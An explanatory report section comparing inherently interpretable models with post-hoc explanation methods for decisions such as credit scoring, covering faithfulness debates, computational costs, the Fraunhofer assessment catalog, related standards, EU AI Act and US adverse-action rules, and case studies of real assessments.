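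For language, interpretable models are hardly an option yet, because the weight-sparse transformers described earlier need far more computation than ordinary ones of similar ability. A developer can sometimes turn the text into a table that an interpretable model can use, as Rudin's team did with written repair reports from the New York power grid. This works if a few named facts from each document are enough for the decision, but the question of faithfulness then applies to the step that extracts those facts.

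### Whether an explanation of a sealed model must be wrong

Rudin argues that a separate explanation either makes the sealed model unnecessary or is sometimes wrong. If the explanation matched the model on every input, the lender could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader can't tell which ones.

The dilemma is a good argument against global surrogates, which are meant to stand in for the whole model. The additive surrogate for the loan scores reproduced every decision but was still wrong about employment. An explanation that covers less of the model's behavior can avoid the dilemma. For example, "With long employment, this applicant would have scored 0.6" is entirely true of the sealed formula, though it could not replace the formula.

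The dispute over COMPAS shows how a surrogate might mislead. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among the features, and concluded that the scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears not to be linear, and that it may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If the scores vary nonlinearly with age, a linear surrogate may wrongly attribute part of the effect of age to race. Rudin presents this only as a possibility, and outsiders can't check it by reading the formula because the formula is secret.

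She also complains that explanations leave out too much. She shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a dog that look almost the same, though one is for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this problem. An assessor can uncover it by also asking for the maps of a few wrong labels.

An interpretable model has no such gap between explanation and model, but an exact explanation can still be uninformative. Eisenberg and colleagues also built a faster version of their method, which blends linear models fitted in advance for different regions of the data. It was about as accurate as the main version, but for 43.8% of the real cases tested, every coefficient for the predicted class was zero. The predictions for those cases varied only with which regions the large network treated as similar, and the explanation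 did not show this.

### Training effort and the cost of each explanation

Readable models can take longer to train. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, optimal sparse trees took about 100 times as long as ordinary decision trees. The optimal trees were smaller but slightly less accurate. IGANN was slower still, and symbolic regression used all the time allowed. The study calls the extra training time an "interpretability tax". It was small in absolute terms because the researchers allowed at most 300 seconds on one processor core for each final model. It could matter more for a lender that has millions of records or retrains every night.

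People's time may cost more than computing time. Rudin notes that universities train researchers in deep learning but not in interpretable methods, and that common software offers little help with interpretable methods.

With external tests, the developer trains the model as usual, and each explanation later requires extra computation. Eisenberg and colleagues timed several methods on ten datasets, always explaining the same predictor. The last column scales their times to 10,000 applications.

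| Source of the explanation | Time per prediction and explanation | 10,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own coefficients | 0.027 seconds | 4.5 minutes |
| LIME | 14.6 seconds | 41 hours |
| Kernel SHAP | 53.7 seconds | 6 days |

These times are long because every query ran a large network. LIME and Kernel SHAP would be far quicker on the loan formula, and TreeSHAP avoids most of the queries for boosted trees. Some tools train a second network to produce attributions directly. They needed between 41 and 105 seconds of preparation per dataset and then about 0.027 seconds per case, so over 10,000 applications the preparation adds little to the time per case. Answering a single what-if question takes one more run of the component, whatever the model. None of these times include checking that the explanation is faithful.

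### Access, secrecy and components already in use

Inspecting an interpretable model requires access to it. Sokol and Vogt point out that only post-hoc methods work when nothing but a system's inputs and outputs is accessible, although some external tests, such as gradient methods, need more access.

Suppliers have a commercial reason to keep models closed. If three rules predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS does, a company that charges for each prediction would lose its income by publishing those rules. Rudin considers this a major obstacle and sees policy as the only way around it. External tests let the supplier keep the formula secret, but a small model is hard to protect, since eight queries are enough to copy the sealed loan component completely. A supplier could also show a readable model to an assessor under a confidentiality agreement. The assessor could then check it exactly, but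 the refused applicant still could not read it.

Secrecy also makes a model's omissions and errors harder to notice and correct. COMPAS scores don't account for how serious the current charge is, and judges are supposed to allow for this themselves. Rudin suspects that many don't know the charge is left out, whereas anyone reading a transparent model would see that. She also calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 2% of forms with two entries. A readable model with 130 features would have the same problem, but a defendant who could see the formula could recalculate the score with the correct entry.

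If the lender has already bought a component, using an interpretable model means replacing it. The lender would need past applications with known outcomes, someone to build the new model, and probably a way out of a contract. Examining the replacement also wouldn't explain last month's refusals, which came from the old component. An assessor can start external tests at once, and these cover last month's refusals if the same version is still running.

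### The case for external tests

Cost and access are practical reasons for accepting external tests. Oh argues in *Position*, a 2024 workshop paper, that these tests are also a legitimate source of scientific knowledge. Oh compares models with human experts. People trust a good diagnostician because of a record of correct diagnoses, although experts often can't say exactly how they decide. In studies Oh cites, experts' reported reasoning often differed from what they paid attention to. Philosophers distinguish *internalist* justification, which requires reasons the person can state, from *externalist* justification, which requires only a reliable process. Oh sees no reason to demand more than externalist justification from a model if it is enough for experts.

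Oh describes how an imperfect explanation can lead to knowledge. For example, an attribution suggests that a diagnostic model relies on a certain protein. Researchers treat this as a hypothesis about the disease, compare it with existing evidence or run an experiment, and use the result to refine the hypothesis and the method. Oh calls this *mediated understanding*. The explanation only has to be true within stated limits, which Oh calls *bounded factivity*. Physicists learn from frictionless models in a similar way.

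This gives Oh a reply to Rudin's dilemma. An interpretable model simplifies the world, and people accept it even though it is wrong in places. An explanation simplifies a model in the same way, so Oh thinks it is inconsistent to accept one simplification and reject the other. Oh also considers local explanations useful in their own right, because they can reveal unusual cases that a global summary would miss.

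Results from Eisenberg and colleagues give this view some support. They created four artificial tasks in which they knew which features determined the label, then scored how well each method found those features, with 1 as a perfect score. The external tests, LIME and integrated gradients, averaged 0.71 and 0.65 when applied to TabICLv2. The researchers' own interpretable model averaged 0.54 and the EBM 0.46. The two interpretable models' explanations were exact, but the models had captured less of the underlying pattern. The researchers list the external tests only for reference, because the scores those tests give to features play no part in any prediction.

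The defence is narrower than its title suggests. Oh assumes that researchers have full access to the model, leaves out generative models, and excludes explanation methods that do no better than random. With that last exclusion, Oh assumes much of what critics dispute, since Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and integrated gradients were often close to guessing about local changes. Oh is also mainly concerned with learning about the world. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), a fuller version of the argument, explicitly separates understanding a phenomenon from understanding a model.

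A refused applicant needs to understand the model. The scientist in Oh's example can discard a misleading attribution after an experiment on the disease, but no experiment on borrowers would show why this component refused this person. The two simplifications also affect the applicant differently. An applicant can see and object to the rule behind a refusal even if the loan formula is wrong about who repays, but if a sealed model and its explanation are both wrong, the applicant may object to a rule the model never used. Rudin can therefore be right about decisions that people may need to contest, and Oh about research in which someone tests the result independently.

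### How separate the routes are

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) criticizes review papers for not distinguishing between explaining a black box and designing an interpretable model. Sokol and Vogt think the distinction itself is vague. A decision tree with thousands of branches is transparent, but hardly anyone can understand it without software that picks out the relevant rules. That software runs after training and produces a separate explanation, so it is post-hoc by the usual definition.

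They also point out that some post-hoc results are completely faithful to the component. An ICE curve records what the component did when one feature changed, and a counterfactual confirmed by querying the component is a fact about it. With a tree, software can find counterfactuals without any queries by comparing neighbouring leaves. In the four-leaf loan tree, the refused applicant's leaf borders two leaves where the loan is granted, one for people with low debt and the other for people with long employment. A search on the sealed component would return the same two counterfactuals.

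Sokol and Vogt suggest asking whether an explanation comes directly from the model, using the model's own features, or from a surrogate, a separate model built to imitate the first. By this test, a counterfactual taken from the leaves of a decision tree is as trustworthy as the tree, even though an algorithm produced it afterwards. A surrogate's coefficient is less trustworthy than the original model, even if the surrogate is perfectly readable.

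Sokol and Vogt have a further reason for caution about the label "interpretable", which is that whether a model is interpretable depends on who is reading it. The engineer who built a model may understand it when a patient or borrower doesn't, and the model's structure limits what it can show them. An external tool can give the borrower a counterfactual and the engineer a curve. Sokol and Vogt still accept Rudin's view that separate explanatory models are unsuitable for high-stakes decisions, so their objection leaves most of her argument intact. But it does mean that a developer who chooses a readable model will still need external tools.

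### The trade-offs side by side

| | Inherently interpretable model | External tests on a sealed model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on tables | The best types are often within one or two points of boosted trees, but further behind tabular foundation models and far behind on some datasets | The developer can use the most accurate model |
| Images and language | Developers can make parts of a model readable; fully readable models can't yet compete | The tests work on the networks in actual use, but their results are harder to verify |
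| Exactness | Exact for the readable part; names of concepts and summaries still need checking | Exact for the inputs tried; surrogates and attributions can mislead |
| Training effort | Sometimes much higher: about 100 times longer for optimal sparse trees than for ordinary ones | None beyond training the original model |
| Computation per explanation | Almost none | From one query to almost a minute per case with Kernel SHAP on a large network |
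| Access | The assessor needs the whole model | Some tests need only outputs; others need gradients, weights or training data |
| Confidentiality | The supplier must reveal the model, at least to the assessor | The supplier can keep the model secret, unless it is small enough to copy through queries |
| Component already bought | The owner must replace it, and the new model can't explain past decisions | Testing can start at once and covers past decisions if the version is unchanged |

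## How an assessor puts the methods to use

The assessment catalog of Poretschkin and colleagues arranges explanation methods and their checks in an order that an assessor can follow. Suppose the lender submits the sealed loan component for assessment. In the catalog's chapter on transparency, the lender first rates the possible damage from a lack of transparency as low, medium or high. If the rating is low, the lender can skip the rest of the chapter.

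In the US, the loan component belongs under high, even though the catalog gives customers' queries about credit as an example of medium. Medium applies only where a lack of transparency can't break the law, and US lenders must by law give reasons for a refusal.

The lender then works through four areas: transparency for users and affected people, transparency for experts, auditability, and changes over time. In each area it analyses the risks, sets objectives, turns them into criteria, takes measures, and documents whether the measures meet the criteria. Because the criteria come before the measures, the lender should commit to a standard before it knows how its explanations will score. An assessor can check this from the dates on the documents.

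### Setting targets and justifying the model

The criteria for an explanation depend on its audience. For applicants, the catalog suggests that an explanation should accurately reflect the component, name the inputs that mattered most and hold for similar cases. It should also help people recognise kinds of input that were absent from the training data, such as a picture of a hand submitted to a network that diagnoses eye disease. For experts, the catalog recommends numerical targets, which can cover the stability and fidelity of explanations, the time allowed to produce one, and whether every output needs one.

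Next, the lender has to document which models it considered, how interpretable they are and why it chose this one. It must justify choosing a model that isn't interpretable. The catalog's list of interpretable types dates from July 2021, so it doesn't cover the newer tabular models with a readable last step. Poretschkin and colleagues call their account of the field a snapshot and tell developers who need a high level of transparency to examine the state of the art at the time of the assessment.

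This measure requires a reason but no experiment, so a lender could satisfy it by writing only that neural networks are more accurate. An assessor should ask for the accuracy of an Explainable Boosting Machine or a small decision tree trained on the same data. On some tabular datasets, the accuracy of these models and the neural network differs by only about a percentage point, which makes the lender's reason weak.

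### Choosing an explanation for each audience

For a decision tree, the catalog tells the developer to show the branch that the case followed. For a linear model, it tells the developer to name the features with the largest coefficients, after putting the inputs on a common scale. The second rule can mislead applicants, because the coefficients are the same for everyone. In the additive version of the loan model,

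0.25 + 0.4·I − 0.2·D + 0.1·E

high income has the largest coefficient, so every refusal letter would name income first. The applicant in the running example has a high income, which raised the score. An assessor should instead ask for each feature's contribution relative to a stated reference.

For sealed models, the catalog lists most of the external tests described earlier, from partial dependence to Shapley values and counterfactuals, but doesn't match them to questions, so the assessor has to check that each method suits what its audience wants to know. A partial dependence curve, for example, can't explain why one applicant was refused. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a counterfactual, while a developer looking for interactions needs individual curves.

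The developer also has to document any pre-processing and consider whether people need it explained. For the loan component, that would include the salary at which income counts as high.

### Testing the explanations

The catalog requires a *sanity check* of the explanation method and gives the shuffled-label check of Adebayo and colleagues as an example. It adds that a heat map should ideally give no meaningful explanation for an input far outside the component's domain. As described earlier, passing such a check is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

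The developer then has to use statistical tests to show that the explanations meet the criteria, especially in cases where the component makes mistakes. However, the catalog's example tests whether a heat map highlights the parts of an image that people consider relevant, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. A map that correctly showed a network relying on a watermark would fail this test, while an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, could pass by tracing the outline of the right object. An assessor should therefore insist on at least one test that changes the input and runs the component again.

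The developer must also show that people find the explanations clear. A study with human testers can establish this if their qualifications roughly match those of the intended audience, and the developer documents how many took part, how it selected them, what it asked and what it found. The measure doesn't require testers to perform a task, so a questionnaire could satisfy it. That isn't enough, because people's ratings in the housing and heat-map experiments didn't reliably reflect what they had understood.

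If the developer uses several methods to meet one criterion, it has to look for gaps that the combination leaves. The catalog also describes an interactive display for finding such weaknesses. In the catalog's example, a pedestrian detector misses a person in a red sweater. Experts mark the sweater and search the dataset for similar pictures to see whether the detector misses the people in those too.

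### Testing again after embedding

The software around a component can override its output. The catalog therefore requires the developer to document that embedding the component in the application has not affected its transparency, and to repeat the tests if there is good reason to suspect that it has. Suppose the lender's software refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past month, whatever their score. An applicant who scored 0.6 but missed a payment would be refused, and no explanation of the score would give the reason. Only a test of the whole application would reveal why the applicant was refused.

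Once the component is in use, the lender needs a tested process for answering applicants' questions. The auditability measures support this by requiring the lender to keep versions of the model, its training data and its software libraries, and to log inputs and outputs. If the model involves chance, the lender may also have to store random seeds or intermediate results. Without these records, a lender that retrains its component every month could not reliably explain a refusal from the month before.

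Eight of the catalog's 16 measures on transparency for users and experts involve tests, though one of these does so only when there is a suspicion about embedding. The other eight require only documentation. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) calls the catalog effective for organising an assessment but "documentation-heavy".

### What the catalog leaves open

The catalog sets no pass marks for explanations. A "significant proportion" of testers must find an explanation clear, and the explanation must hold for a "significant number" of similar cases, but the developer decides what these phrases mean and justifies the choice. A fixed number would hardly suit both a medical diagnosis and a film recommendation. Still, a target that sounds strict can fail to catch an error. For example, the additive surrogate for the loan scores would meet a target of 95% explained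 variance despite its error about employment.

The catalog's fidelity criterion doesn't prevent this, because it compares only outputs. An assessor who cares about how the component treats employment has to add a criterion for it, such as the largest error in the predicted effect of changing employment.

A component that misses a target can still pass. The developer documents the shortfall, and the assessor judges whether the remaining risks, taken together, are negligible, acceptable or unacceptable, though two careful assessors could reach different verdicts on the same component.

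### Three other standards and catalogs

The ISO/IEC technical specification TS 6254 covers more methods than the Fraunhofer catalog and sorts them into the four families described at the start. It includes evaluating a system's explanations in the verification and validation stage, and it lists the objectives of auditors, regulators and people affected by a system separately. It is mainly a guide to objectives and approaches, so an assessor can use it to find a suitable method but would still need a target from elsewhere.

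*Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (DIN SPEC 91528), published by the German standards body DIN in August 2026, covers documentation. It is organised around eight guiding questions, including what information to provide, who provides it to whom, and at which stage of the system's life. One worked example applies the questions to Article 13 of the EU AI Act. The specification can help a lender find missing information, but complete documentation can still contain a false explanation.

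The audit catalog of TÜV AUSTRIA, an inspection and certification company, has tests at its centre, but they are tests of performance. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, set out three requirements:

- a precise statistical definition of the cases for which the system is meant
- minimum levels of performance that depend on the risk
- a statistical test of those levels on independent samples of such cases

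Like any accuracy test, this doesn't show how the component reaches its outputs. But the first requirement would also help test explanations. Once the lender has defined its intended applicants, an assessor can draw a fresh sample of them and check the explanations on it, so the supplier can't choose the cases.

### What EU law requires

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that *deployers*, the organisations that use it, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that describe, among other things and where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. The article doesn't require an interpretable model or any particular external test.

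Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain clearly what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring of individuals is a listed high-risk use. Attributions for the loan score would not be enough on their own, because the decision also depends on the cut-off of 0.5 and on anything that staff did with the score.

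The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026, reported that month in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter of the act from Article 13, so a lender should check the amended text before assuming that this right has been delayed too.

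No assessment under the catalogs proves that a system complies with the act. The act relies on *harmonised standards*. A provider that follows one can presume it meets the corresponding requirements. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, point out that these standards were still incomplete in January 2026 and that the Fraunhofer catalog isn't one of them. They consider the catalog useful preparation for the formal procedure.

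### US notices of credit refusal

A US creditor that refuses an application must send an *adverse action notice* with the principal reasons. Congress introduced this duty in 1976, and Regulation B sets out the details. Shanklin and colleagues quote the regulation's official interpretation, under which the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In effect, this makes faithfulness a legal requirement. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms, but the statute and the official interpretation still stand. A 2026 rule also left the notices in place.

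The creditor doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it may use its own method of choosing reasons. For example, the official interpretation allows it to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark.

These two methods can give different reasons for a refusal. In the additive loan model, the refused applicant is 0.10 below the average of all applicants on debt and 0.05 below on employment, so debt is the first reason. Applicants with high income, high debt and long employment have the lowest passing score, 0.55. Compared with them, the refused applicant falls short only on employment.

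Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for complex models, for which the bank later filed a patent application. As Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose an approved profile as the reference.
3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors by Shapley values. The score here is the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse.
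4. Name the factors with the largest contributions in the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the cut-off, because the refusal notice should show where the application fell short. The procedure allows this, although the bank's illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature. Even a reference near the cut-off may not determine the reasons. Under the original loan formula, one approved profile differs from the refused applicant only in having low debt, and another only in having long employment. Both score 0.6, but the choice between them determines whether debt or employment is the only reason for the refusal.

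Interactions between inputs cause a further problem. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
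| High use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, even though correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the record of credit use contained an error, the applicant would not know to look for it. But the notices are meant to help people correct mistakes and improve their applications, as well as to discourage discrimination.

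Ranking factors by the last column can fail when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. If both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the last column would show zero for both. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which ranking is legally preferable. An assessor can at least calculate both rankings and look closely at refusals where they produce different reasons.

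### Real assessments

In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald applied the Fraunhofer catalog to an art installation. A webcam records a viewer's face, a neural network classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film the viewer is watching continues accordingly. They examined only reliability and fairness, and skipped the transparency chapter because they rated the need for transparency as low. The system's reliability could have been certified after better testing and documentation. Its fairness would have needed major improvements first, and no development team remained to make them.

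The low rating is questionable. The catalog allows it only if a lack of transparency can't violate legal requirements. In their 2026 study, the same researchers classify facial emotion recognition as high-risk under the AI Act and list Article 13 among the requirements it must meet. If the act applies to the installation, the catalog's rule would require a high rating for transparency.

For the 2026 study, Autischer and colleagues rebuilt the network so that they could fix its faults. The rebuilt version was right about 54% of the time, and its documentation gave no sign of a deeper problem. Testing showed that its average confidence was only about 27%, compared with the 25% that an even spread over four emotions would give. The finding supports their conclusion that tests can expose faults that documentation misses, though the low confidence may partly reflect a training method that didn't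 reward realistic probabilities.

They then trained a larger network on more varied data. Its accuracy was 68% and its average confidence 79%. They count the higher confidence as a gain in reliability, but it exceeds the accuracy by about 11 points, so this network is overconfident, whereas the earlier one was underconfident.

The result also depended on targets the researchers set themselves. The network passed because its accuracy was above their minimum of 60%, and they judged a gap of almost eight points between racial groups acceptable. Accuracy was only 46% for people aged 70 or over. The researchers recorded this as a known limitation because they could find no more training data and older people were not the installation's main audience. They acknowledge that assessing their own system provides weaker evidence than an independent assessment would.

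Experian, a credit information company, commissioned the research institute Fraunhofer IPA to examine Transaction Miner, the machine learning component of its fraud detection system. According to the trade article *Independent AI Inspection*, the review took four months and drew on the draft EU law, a TÜV AUSTRIA white paper and the Fraunhofer IAIS catalog. The institute found that Experian had developed the component correctly and that its results were comprehensible.

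The article's figures measure performance. In a trial with an online retailer, 99.9% of the orders that the component passed as legitimate were not fraudulent, and the number that staff had to check fell from about 7,000 a month to 300. The first figure is hard to judge without the overall rate of fraud, because if only one order in a thousand were fraudulent, a component that passed every order would do equally well. The article doesn't describe how the reviewers tested whether the results were comprehensible, or to whom. A retailer that wanted to rely on this part of the verdict would need to ask Experian for the criteria and the test results.
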